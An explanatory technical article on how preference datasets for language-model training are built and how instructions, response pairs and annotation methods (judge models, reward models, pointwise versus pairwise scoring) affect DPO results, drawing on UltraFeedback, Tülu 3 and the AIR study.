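# Preference dataset design: how annotations, instructions and response pairs affect what a model learns

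## How a preference dataset is made and how a model learns from it

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons for training a language model. Each entry, called a preference pair, holds an instruction and two responses, one marked as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). Developers usually train on this data after pretraining, which gives the model its general command of language and facts from a large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate good responses to instructions. The rejected responses add examples of what to write less often, which SFT does not provide. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to judge two answers than to write an expert one.

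The developers of a preference dataset decide which instructions to include, which responses to pair, and how to annotate them, which means producing the score or comparison that determines the chosen response. Most developers have changed these components together, so *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varies them one at a time.

### Building a pair

UltraFeedback, a public dataset, is a good example because so much later work copies its procedure. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) began with 63,967 instructions from six existing collections. They took all the training questions from two sets that target truthfulness, 10,000 instructions from each of two sets of synthetic requests and dialogues, 20,000 from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, and the rest from a large compilation of classical language-processing tasks.

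The team then collected responses from a pool of 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B, with four picked at random to answer each instruction. They included several sizes from the same model family because models in a family tend to write alike. If one family had always given the best answers, a model trained on the data could have learned to copy its style instead of its quality. The team also gave each responding model a randomly drawn principle, such as one about honesty, to vary its behaviour further.

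The annotator, which can be a person or a model, was GPT-4 acting as a judge model, a language model that writes out a score or verdict. It rated each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each score, and had to give a reason for each rating. All four responses to an instruction appeared in the same prompt so that GPT-4 would judge them by the same standard. In total, it rated 255,864 responses.

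Four responses can form six pairs. Cui and colleagues count 340,025 pairs in all, slightly below the maximum, probably because tied responses cannot form a pair. Most people train on a much smaller version, for which Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, kept one pair per instruction. The response with the highest mean score became the chosen one, and one of the other three, drawn at random, became the rejected one. They drew at random instead of taking the lowest-scoring response because this gave more variety and made the training task harder.

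Suppose the four responses have mean scores of 4.5, 4.0, 3.25 and 2.0. The response at 4.5 is the chosen one, and its partner is picked at random, so it could be the near-equal at 4.0 or the poor answer at 2.0. The margin, which is the difference between the two annotation scores, would be 0.5 with the first partner and 2.5 with the second. The finished pair records which response scored higher but not the margin.

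This version is still in use. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes it as 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs. UltraFeedback's popularity has some experimental support. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on each of 14 preference datasets. UltraFeedback gave the best average over their benchmarks, 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the model before preference training.

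### From comparisons to rewards

To learn from pairs, a training method needs some assumption about how quality turns into preference. Nearly all of them adopt the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number representing how well $y$ answers $x$, and nobody observes it directly. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a reward for $y_w$ that is 1 higher than the reward for $y_l$ gives about 0.73.

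The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding ten points to both responses doesn't change it, so a comparison alone gives no information about absolute quality, meaning how good a response is regardless of what it is compared with.

The older way of learning from pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), estimates the reward first. Developers take a copy of the SFT model and add a layer that outputs a single number. They train this reward model to give chosen responses higher numbers than rejected ones by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. The model they want to improve then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty, whose strength is set by a parameter $\beta$,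 keeps the model close to where it started. Without it, the model could drift towards text that the reward model scores inaccurately. In RLHF, the preference pairs affect the final model only through the reward model.

### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same pairs but dispenses with the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward $r$, the model that strikes the best balance between high reward and the penalty has a known form:

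$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In this expression $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to instruction $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually the starting model, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

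$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the instruction alone, so it cancels as soon as the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss in terms of probabilities that the model can supply:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

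$\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over pairs in the dataset, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$. The difference of logarithms on the right is called the log-ratio because it equals the logarithm of the response's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. It is zero if the probability is unchanged, positive if the response has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. The log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$ acts as an implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$.

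Training changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and the gradient gives that direction:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ means the rate of change with respect to the parameters. The second bracket raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. (SFT minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, in the notation of *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025), so it only raises the likelihood of the response it trains on.) The factor in front, $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, is a weight between 0 and 1 that scales each pair's effect on the update. When Rafailov and colleagues removed it, the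 model's output could degenerate.

For example, suppose a pair is trained on with $\beta = 0.1$, the value that *Zephyr* and *AIR* both use. Before the first update, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$ and the weight is 0.5. Suppose that later in training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The chosen response is then about 7.4 times as likely as at the start, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as likely. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1. Their difference, the implicit margin, is 0.3, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.3) = 0.554$ and the weight is $\sigma(-0.3) = 0.426$.

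The model therefore learns less from pairs it already separates correctly. If the log-ratios had been reversed, with −1 for the chosen response and +2 for the rejected one, the weight would have risen to 0.574. The weight falls gradually as the gap grows. At this $\beta$, the chosen response's log-ratio has to be about 22 higher than the rejected one's before the weight drops to 0.1.

Two properties of the loss matter for dataset design. First, the loss doesn't use the annotation scores, so at the start of training it treats a pair with a score margin of 0.5 the same as a pair with a margin of 2.5. The implicit margin that develops later depends on the model, not on the annotator. Second, the loss constrains only the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one produce the same implicit margin of 0.3 as +2 and −1, so the loss can fall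 while the chosen response becomes less likely.

DPO saves a good deal of computing and engineering because it drops the reward model and needs no new responses during training, but it may also perform slightly worse. Ivison and colleagues trained models on identical preference data and found that PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. PPO's gains were mostly in coding, safety and reasoning, while DPO did better on truthfulness.

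### Who writes the responses

Reinforcement learning researchers call the model being trained the policy. On-policy responses come from that model, and off-policy responses come from other models or from people. UltraFeedback is entirely off-policy for almost any model that someone trains today. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, by contrast, the starting model writes both responses in each pair. If people reuse a public dataset and don't have the SFT model that wrote its responses, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fitting the reference model to the chosen responses, to narrow the mismatch between that model and the data.

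Many datasets also mix responses from the model being trained with responses from other models. For the Tülu 3 family of open models, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) generated responses with their own SFT model and with other models, then paired them.

For a fixed dataset, "on-policy" means that the starting model wrote the responses. The term is slightly loose because, after the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote them. PPO and online versions of DPO address this by collecting new responses throughout training.

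### Preference training in current pipelines

Tülu 3 has three training stages after pretraining: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model earns a reward only when a check confirms that its answer is correct. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps that order and reports that RLVR works better when it starts from a DPO model than from an SFT model. Other training pipelines end with preference training. In *Ministral 3* (2026), an online form of DPO comes after reinforcement learning to improve conversation, with a reward model scoring the model's own responses. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) also adds online DPO as an extra alignment step, but changes the loss to use the reward model's probability that one response beats the other, so a 55% probability has a weaker effect than one near 100%.

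Preference tuning looks more dispensable for reasoning and agent work. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's text on reinforcement learning, notes that teams often skip it when a program can check the outcome, on the grounds that it shapes taste well but correctness poorly. Preference data therefore seems to remain in use where quality is a matter of judgement, and to be used somewhat less elsewhere. This inference is based on developers who publish their training methods. Lambert and colleagues observed in November 2024 that the post-training data had not been released for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between answers.

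### The common starting model and benchmarks

Several experiments on dataset design, including *AIR*, start from the same checkpoint, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT. This is Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model after the first stage of Tülu 3 training, which was two passes of SFT on a mixture of about 939,000 prompts with responses. The checkpoint has had no preference training, so any later change comes from the pairs and the training method. It is getting old, and findings on it may not all transfer to newer models. *GAW-PO* (2026), for example, starts from the 7-billion-parameter SFT version of Olmo 3 and uses about 209,000 pairs.

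Lambert and colleagues published the scores of the 8-billion-parameter model after each stage, which give some idea of what preference training can do from this starting point:

| Benchmark | Method of scoring | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Judge model | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| IFEval | Automatic check | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| GSM8K | Known answer | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
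| MMLU | Known answer | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 |

The biggest jump by far is on AlpacaEval 2, which uses 805 instructions from users. The score is the percentage of cases in which GPT-4, acting as the judge, prefers the model's response to a baseline model's. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so the usual figure is a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for this.

The other judge-scored benchmarks differ mostly in their prompts and in how the judge evaluates responses. As He and colleagues ran them, Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts, and the judge compares each response with one from an early GPT-4, while WildBench has 1,024 real user queries, and the judge uses a checklist for each task. MT-Bench has only 80 multi-turn conversations, which the judge scores from 1 to 10.

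The remaining benchmarks have answers that a program can check. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems, and MMLU tests factual knowledge across many subjects. IFEval tests whether responses meet requirements such as having exactly three paragraphs. LiveBench regularly adds questions from recent sources, so that they are less likely to be in a model's training data. He and colleagues ran an edition with 1,136 questions.

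The two kinds of benchmark can rank models very differently. In the Tülu 3 comparison, another open model, Magpie 8B, scored 49.0 on AlpacaEval 2, well ahead of the finished Tülu 3 model at 34.5. But it scored only 38.8 against 82.4 on IFEval, and 61.2 against 87.6 on GSM8K. Lambert and colleagues caution that many of the lowest scores in their table come from formatting failures and repetition, so the gap in ability is probably smaller than it looks. Still, a model can get higher scores from a judge without getting better at tasks with a right answer. The risk is greater when a judge model also annotated the training pairs, because some of the gain may then come from learning what judge models reward.

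## How the effect of one component can be measured

When a model improves after training on a new preference dataset, the cause could be the instructions, the responses, the annotations or a combination. To find out which, researchers have to change one component and keep the others fixed. This is difficult because the responses depend on the instructions, and the annotations depend on the responses.

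### Where one component ends and the next begins

He and colleagues define each component by a decision the dataset's developer makes. The instruction component is which requests to include. The annotation component is how each response is scored, which covers the annotator, the judging prompt and the method of turning the annotator's output into a number. The response-pair component is which two responses to pair, which covers who wrote them, how high they scored and how far apart their scores are.

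These decisions feed into a chain:

instruction → candidate responses → scores → preference pair → trained model

Developers make choices about response pairs at two points in this chain. Before any scoring, they choose the models that write the responses. They can pair responses by score only after the scoring is done.

Changing one component of a preference dataset often changes others. Suppose a developer replaces the instruction "Tell me about Venus" with "Explain in one paragraph why Venus is hotter than Mercury". Given the first instruction, some of four models may write about the planet and others about the goddess, and their responses might score 8, 7, 5 and 3. Given the second, all four will probably write about the greenhouse effect, and the scores might be 8, 8, 7 and 7. Replacing the instruction has therefore also changed the responses, their scores and the pairs available.

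Changing the annotator keeps the instructions and responses the same but can change which pairs the dataset contains. If one annotator scores four responses 8, 7, 7 and 5, the two 7s tie, leaving five usable pairs. If another scores them 8, 8, 8 and 6, only three pairs are usable. The datasets differ even though the annotators never rank a pair in opposite orders. Ties are common in practice. He and colleagues found that margins of 0 (ties) and 1 were the most frequent on their ten-point scale.

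In both examples, it makes sense to attribute the change to the decision that the developer altered and to count any resulting changes as part of its effect. This rule works less well for filters that use scores. He et al. test a filter that 
collects five responses to each instruction from different models, scores them, and keeps the instruction if the variance of the scores is at most 1.5. An instruction with scores of 8, 7, 7, 7 and 6 passes (variance 0.4), and one with 9, 8, 7, 5 and 2 fails (variance 6.2). Formally, the filter selects instructions, but the same instruction could pass with one annotator and fail with another, or pass once a weak model is removed from the pool.

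The filter also limits the margins. If five scores have a variance of at most 1.5, the highest and lowest differ by at most $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$, or by at most 3 if the scores are whole numbers. If the pairs come from the same five responses, the filter removes every pair with a margin of 4 or more. Pairs with margins that large did worst when He and colleagues compared margins in a separate experiment, so some of the benefit they credit to the instructions could come from the margins.

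Filtering responses can also change which instructions remain in the dataset. A developer who keeps only pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8, for example, discards the instructions that no model answered well.

### Direct effects and effects through the responses

A change of instructions can affect the trained model directly, or by drawing different responses from the models that answer. Let $P(a, b)$ be the benchmark score after training on instructions $a$ with responses $b$, where the annotator scores the responses afresh each time. Let $Y(x)$ be the responses that the models write to instructions $x$. Replacing $x$ with $x'$ then has a total effect that splits into two parts:

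$$P(x', Y(x')) - P(x, Y(x)) = \underbrace{P(x', Y(x)) - P(x, Y(x))}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{P(x', Y(x')) - P(x', Y(x))}_{\text{effect through the responses}}$$

Researchers would measure the direct effect by attaching the old responses to the new instructions. This effect isn't zero, because DPO trains on the probability of a response given its instruction, and the annotator also reads the instruction. In the Venus example, the annotator would now prefer any competent response about the planet to one about the goddess. Clearer instructions would also draw out more focused responses, which is probably the main reason to write them, but this experiment misses that effect because it keeps the old responses.

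When researchers select different instructions instead of rewriting existing ones, they can't hold the responses fixed, because a response to one instruction usually doesn't answer another. Experiments that compare sets of instructions therefore measure the total effect, which includes the effect of the different responses. Researchers can still use the same response models, annotator and pairing rule for each set.

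The effect of annotations is easier to isolate because they are made after the responses. With DPO, an experiment can measure the full effect of a new annotator by keeping the instructions and candidate responses fixed. PPO collects new responses throughout training, so part of the annotator's effect comes through responses that did not exist at the time of annotation.

### Comparing whole datasets

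In 2024, Ivison and colleagues compared four factors in preference training: the data, the algorithm, the reward model, and the instructions the model answers during PPO. Better data gave the largest gains, up to 8% in instruction following and truthfulness. PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5% in maths and 1.2% in general domains. Better reward models improved maths results by up to 5% but made little difference elsewhere, and changing the PPO instructions helped only when the new ones closely matched the test.

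These figures have different baselines. The 8% compares models trained on the best data with the model before preference training, whereas the algorithm figures compare PPO with DPO on the same data. Data still looks like the biggest factor when the 14 datasets are compared with each other, since their average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

That range doesn't show which component was responsible. UltraFeedback averaged 61.0 and HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons, averaged 58.1. The two datasets differ in their instructions, response models, annotators and size (60,908 pairs in UltraFeedback and 158,530 in HH-RLHF). The 2.9-point gap combines the effects of all these differences, some of which may have offset others.

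Training on the 2024 data from Chatbot Arena reduced the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the annotations, that the volunteers who voted tend to prefer more toxic answers. But visitors to the site also wrote the instructions, so the drop might have come from a large number of harmful requests, or from the particular models that answered them.

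Ivison and colleagues could attribute a difference in results to a more specific cause when two datasets shared most of their contents. They trained on two versions of UltraFeedback, one that ranked responses by GPT-4's overall score and one that ranked them by the average of its four separate ratings. The trained models' average scores were 60.3 and 61.0 respectively, so the change in annotation raised the average by 0.7 points.

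They also split UltraFeedback by the strength of the response models. Training on 10,000 pairs from the strongest, middle and weakest groups gave averages of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. They infer that GPT-4's annotations matter more than the response models' strength. The results do suggest that strength made little difference here, but the experiment didn't vary the annotations, so it doesn't measure how much they matter.

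A third split, by instruction source, is harder to interpret because the subsets ranged in size from 811 to 20,939 pairs. Among subsets of similar size, FLAN scored 1.0 point higher than ShareGPT (58.9 to 57.9), and UltraChat scored 0.5 points higher than Evol-Instruct (58.6 to 58.1).

Detailed labels can show how datasets differ. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to label the task, difficulty and quality of each instruction, and a reward model to score both responses and check whether the chosen one was better. The datasets included UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and the Tülu 3 preference data. According to the paper, systematic comparisons are scarce partly because few public datasets come with such labels. The labels can rule out some explanations. If two datasets have the same mix of difficulty, difficulty can't explain why one trains a better model. But datasets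 that differ in difficulty usually differ in other ways too, so a correlation between a label and performance is weak evidence of cause.

### Changing one component or several

Researchers can measure the effect of one component by changing it and keeping the others fixed. With three components and three options for each, this requires one baseline run and six variations, compared with 27 runs for a factorial design, which tests every combination.

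The factorial design can reveal interactions, in which the effect of one choice depends on another. For example, a margin of 2 might work best with one annotator and a margin of 3 with another. Researchers who use only the first annotator would miss this difference.

As part of their PPO work, Ivison and colleagues ran a small factorial experiment that combined two sizes of reward model, two sets of reward model training data, and two sets of instructions for PPO. One set of instructions came from UltraFeedback and the other added more maths and code.

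| Reward model | GSM8K, UltraFeedback instructions | GSM8K, added maths and code | Overall average, UltraFeedback instructions | Overall average, added maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, trained on UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 54.5 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, trained on a mixture | 51.0 | 50.5 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, trained on UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 56.5 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, trained on a mixture | 51.5 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

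The added maths and code instructions slightly reduced the overall average with every reward model, so this result doesn't depend on the choice of reward model. On GSM8K, they raised the score with two reward models and lowered it with the other two, but these differences are small enough to be noise. The effect depended more clearly on the reward model when Ivison and colleagues used instructions from GSM8K's own training set. With a 70B reward model, the maths score rose from 46% to as much as 62%, but with the 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, it was lower than with UltraFeedback's instructions.

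Some experiments change two components at once. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) kept the instructions and starting model of Tülu 3 but changed the responses and the annotations. They replaced the strong response models with small ones, and instead of asking GPT-4o for scores, they assumed that the larger of two small models had written the better response. The resulting model performed about as well as Tülu 3. This is good evidence that the cheaper combination works, but it doesn't show whether each change was harmless by itself or whether a loss from one cancelled a gain from the other.

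In another experiment, Geng and colleagues isolated the effect of the annotations by reversing them. They paired responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with responses from a 3B model to the same 50,000 instructions. Training the 8B model to prefer its own responses raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, and training it to prefer the 3B model's responses lowered it to 63.2. Both runs used the same text, so apart from any chance variation between runs, the 1.1-point gap comes from which responses were marked as preferred.

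Researchers can also test every combination of options within one component. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses per instruction from the starting model and scored them with a reward model. They picked seven: the highest and lowest scorers, the one closest to the mean, and those closest to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven responses can form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained four starting models on each, for 84 runs. Comparing the runs shows how the best rejected response depends on the chosen one, but all of them used the same instructions and reward model.

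### Keeping one response and swapping the other

Even a grid like this can't vary the chosen response's score, the rejected response's score and the margin independently, because any two determine the third. If researchers keep the chosen response and widen the margin, the rejected response's score must fall. An effect of margin measured this way is therefore also an effect of the rejected response's quality.

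Pan and colleagues show how much an experiment's design can change the measured effect. They first built four datasets, covering each combination of better or worse chosen responses and a large or small gap in reward-model score between chosen and rejected responses. Widening the gap appeared to add 4.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the chosen responses were better and 3.0 when they were worse.

But the datasets with larger gaps also had better chosen responses. In the high-quality pair of datasets, the chosen responses averaged −2.98 with the large gap and −3.56 with the small one, on a scale where higher is better. In the low-quality pair, they averaged −5.15 with the large gap and −6.59 with the small one.

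Pan and colleagues then made counterfactual versions of the two high-quality datasets by keeping every chosen response and replacing only the rejected one. Narrowing the average gap from 3.54 to 1.92 in one dataset lowered performance by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 in the other raised performance by 0.8. The widening changed the gap by 3.17, compared with 2.20 in the original comparison, but had a much smaller effect. This means that most of the apparent benefit of a wide gap had come from the higher quality of the chosen responses.

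Counterfactual pairs are probably the cleanest way to test one response's contribution. But they test the whole response, and a lower-scoring replacement may also be shorter or written in a different style.

### The AIR protocol

*AIR* (He and colleagues) applies the one-at-a-time approach to all three components. The study drew responses from 17 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, including the starting model. Its standard procedure collected eight responses per instruction, four on-policy and four off-policy, though some experiments used only four or five in total. It sampled the on-policy responses at a high temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, so that they would differ from one another.

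The main annotator, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored responses from 0 to 9. Most instructions came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations people had shared online. After He and colleagues removed the longest entries, 33,717 remained. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, except in the final experiment, which combined their best choices and used 14,000. They always trained with DPO for one epoch (a single pass through the data), with the same learning rate, batch size and $\beta$.

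The experiments differ in how well they isolate their target:

| What the researchers varied | What they report keeping the same | What could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Judging prompt | Instructions, candidate responses, number of pairs | Which response wins, margins |
| Score variance of instructions | Annotator, scoring method | Responses, margins, topics |
| Margin | Approximate number of pairs | Instructions, absolute quality |
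| Chosen response's score | Distribution of margins | Instructions, rejected response's score |
| Mix of on-policy and off-policy responses | Pairs per instruction, distribution of margins | Writing style, absolute quality |

The judging-prompt experiment is the cleanest because anything else that changes is a result of the new scores. Matching the margins, as in the last two rows, is useful, but it excludes any effect that works through the margins and may require unusual pairs. For example, four responses from the same model will often have similar scores, so the pairs with wide margins may not be typical of what that model writes.

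He and colleagues repeated their main experiments with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the annotator. They also used instructions from UltraFeedback to repeat their comparison of judging prompts. The best option in each comparison generally stayed the same, so the findings are less likely to be specific to one judge model or one set of instructions, although the researchers didn't change both at once.

The repeats don't show whether the result depends on the starting model or the algorithm, because every run started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and used DPO. Results from Ivison and colleagues suggest that the starting model could matter a lot. When they added maths and code instructions to PPO with their 70B reward model, the average for a 13B model built on Llama 2 fell from 62.8 to 62.4. For an 8B model built on Llama 3, it fell from 65.8 to 58.9, mainly because the reasoning score dropped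 from 60.8 to 40.6. A single failed run might explain the larger drop, but an experiment on the 13B model alone would have missed it.

*AIR* also doesn't report training any model more than once with different random seeds, which control things like the order of the data. Pan and colleagues average three runs. Without repeated runs, it's hard to tell a small effect from chance. One of the judging prompts in *AIR*, which asks for a short explanation before scoring two responses, came second of six with both annotators on ShareGPT instructions, with averages of 41.75 and 41.90. On UltraFeedback instructions it came fifth, with 40.74. This difference could be a real interaction between the prompt and the instructions, or just noise.

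The benchmarks also add uncertainty. If each of Arena-Hard's 500 prompts counts as a win or a loss, a score of 34 has a standard error of about 2 points. Differences of about a point in *AIR* are therefore weak evidence by themselves. Its largest effects, such as the gap of more than 9 points between high-scoring and low-scoring chosen responses, are much too large to be explained by this error.

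## How responses are scored and compared

The annotation experiments in *AIR* cover the type of annotator, the judging prompt, and the way a judge model's output becomes a score.

### Judge models and reward models

He and colleagues first compared two types of annotator, each scoring four responses per instruction. One was Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a classifier-based reward model. The other was their main judge model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model that writes out its score. Training on the judge model's annotations gave better results on every benchmark than training on the reward model's, by an average of 1.4 points.

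This is surprising because the reward model, Skywork, did much better on RewardBench, the usual test for annotators. RewardBench measures how often an annotator picks the better of two responses across 2,985 instructions. Skywork scored 94.3 and ranked first at the time, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 84.0 and ranked fortieth.

Skywork may lead partly because it resembles GPT-4. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared an earlier version of Skywork with their own reward model on RewardBench's hardest chat questions. The two models scored within 2.2 points of each other when people had supplied the correct answers, but Skywork was ahead by 10.8 to 19.2 points when GPT-4 had supplied them, possibly because Skywork's training data contained GPT-4's judgements. This is a reason to distrust the ranking, but it doesn't explain why the judge model did better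 in *AIR*.

Ties might explain some of the difference. A judge model that scores in whole numbers produces many ties, and tied pairs are dropped from the dataset. A reward model outputs decimals and almost never ties, so it also ranks responses that are practically equal. He and colleagues don't report removing these near-ties, so the reward model's dataset may have included more pairs with an arbitrary ranking. The judge model was also much larger, with 70 billion parameters compared with the reward model's 27 billion.

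*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite result. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of its own responses, using either the Skywork reward model or a plain judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to choose the winner. They kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest differences in score, which removes near-ties. The model trained on Skywork's labels scored 41.5 on AlpacaEval and 55.1 on Arena-Hard, compared with 33.4 and 51.0 for the one trained on the judge's labels. The judge's labels gave slightly better results only on FollowBench, which tests requests with up to five constraints. The two studies differ in too many ways to say that the filter caused the reversal, but together they give no grounds for preferring judge models in general.

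### Scoring one response or two

He and colleagues then kept the same judge model and varied its prompt. The simplest prompt, which is pointwise, shows one response and asks for a score from 0 to 9 without further guidance. The plain pairwise prompt shows two responses and asks for a score for each. Other pairwise prompts add guidelines (for example, that 6–7 means a strong response with minor room for improvement), ask for a short list of pros and cons before the scores, or do both. The most elaborate one has the judge answer, for each response, four to seven yes/no questions that another model has written for that instruction.

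Judge models often favour a response because of its position in the pair, so He et al. ran each pairwise comparison in both orders and averaged the scores. For four responses, this takes 12 calls to the judge, while pointwise scoring takes four.

These are the average scores over five benchmarks after training. The starting model averaged 34.03.

| Judging prompt | Llama judge, ShareGPT instructions | Qwen judge, ShareGPT instructions | Llama judge, UltraFeedback instructions |
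|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, plain | 43.45 | 43.42 | 42.66 |
| Pairwise, plain | 41.47 | 41.27 | 41.34 |
| Pairwise, guidelines | 41.30 | 41.79 | 41.35 |
| Pairwise, explanation | 41.75 | 41.90 | 40.74 |
| Pairwise, guidelines and explanation | 41.23 | 41.04 | 41.93 |
| Pairwise, fine-grained questions, guidelines and explanation | 40.33 | 40.81 | 40.51 |

Three averages in *AIR* don't match the benchmark scores printed beside them, so the table here gives recalculated values. The most important mismatch for this comparison is in plain pairwise scoring with UltraFeedback instructions, where *AIR* reports an average of 41.70 but the five scores average 41.34. Pointwise scoring leads by about 1 point using the reported average and 1.3 using the recalculated one.

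Every prompt improved the starting model by more than 6 points, so even the worst annotations were useful. Some of the smaller differences between prompts may be noise. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report 95% intervals of about ±2.7 points on Arena-Hard for their DPO models. An error that large on one benchmark moves a five-benchmark average by about 0.5 points, and the other benchmarks and the randomness of training add more error.

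By that standard, the four pairwise prompts that lack fine-grained questions can't be ranked reliably. Their scores are within 0.5 points of each other in the first column, 0.9 in the second and 1.2 in the third, and their order changes between columns. The prompt using guidelines with an explanation came last of the four in both ShareGPT columns and first with UltraFeedback instructions.

Pointwise scoring's lead is more convincing. It came first in all three experiments. If all six prompts were equally good and the experiments were independent, the same prompt would come first every time only once in 36 times. The experiments aren't fully independent, though, since they share a starting model and benchmarks. Pointwise scoring also had the highest score each time on LiveBench and on Eurus, a suite of coding, maths, reasoning and instruction-following tests. Both check answers automatically,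 so the gain doesn't come only from matching another judge model's preferences. Fine-grained questions came last all three times, but twice by just 0.2 points.

### Why pairwise judging might do worse

He et al. suggest that showing two responses at once overloads the judge. Direct comparison may also draw attention to style. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), using responses from MT-Bench. They noted which of two responses a judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing one to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts, and asked the judge again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases with pairwise judging and 9% with pointwise scoring.

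One of their judges, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is also the second annotator in *AIR*. Its preferences flipped in 32.3% of pairwise cases and 8.9% of pointwise ones. Some of these flips may be legitimate, because the "flattering" rewrite was meant to be polite, considerate and supportive, and many users would call that an improvement.

A second experiment avoids this problem because the judge only had to assess whether responses met three formatting requirements that a program could check. Tripathi and colleagues made responses that broke one, two or all three requirements and rewrote them in an assertive tone. Pairwise judges then picked the correct response much less often, especially when the other response broke only one or two requirements. The accuracy of pointwise scoring barely changed.

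When both responses met every requirement, pointwise scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases. Pairwise judges could also declare a tie, but did so in only 2% to 7%. Pairwise judging therefore produces a winner even when the responses are equally good, and in a preference dataset each of these choices would become a training label. Averaging scores over both response orders can have a similar effect in *AIR*. If response A scores 7 in one order and 8 in the other, and response B scores 7 both times, A wins by half a point.

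Pairwise judgments can also contradict each other. On UltraFeedback responses, Tripathi and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct preferred response A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 7.6% of samples. This can't happen if each response has one fixed score.

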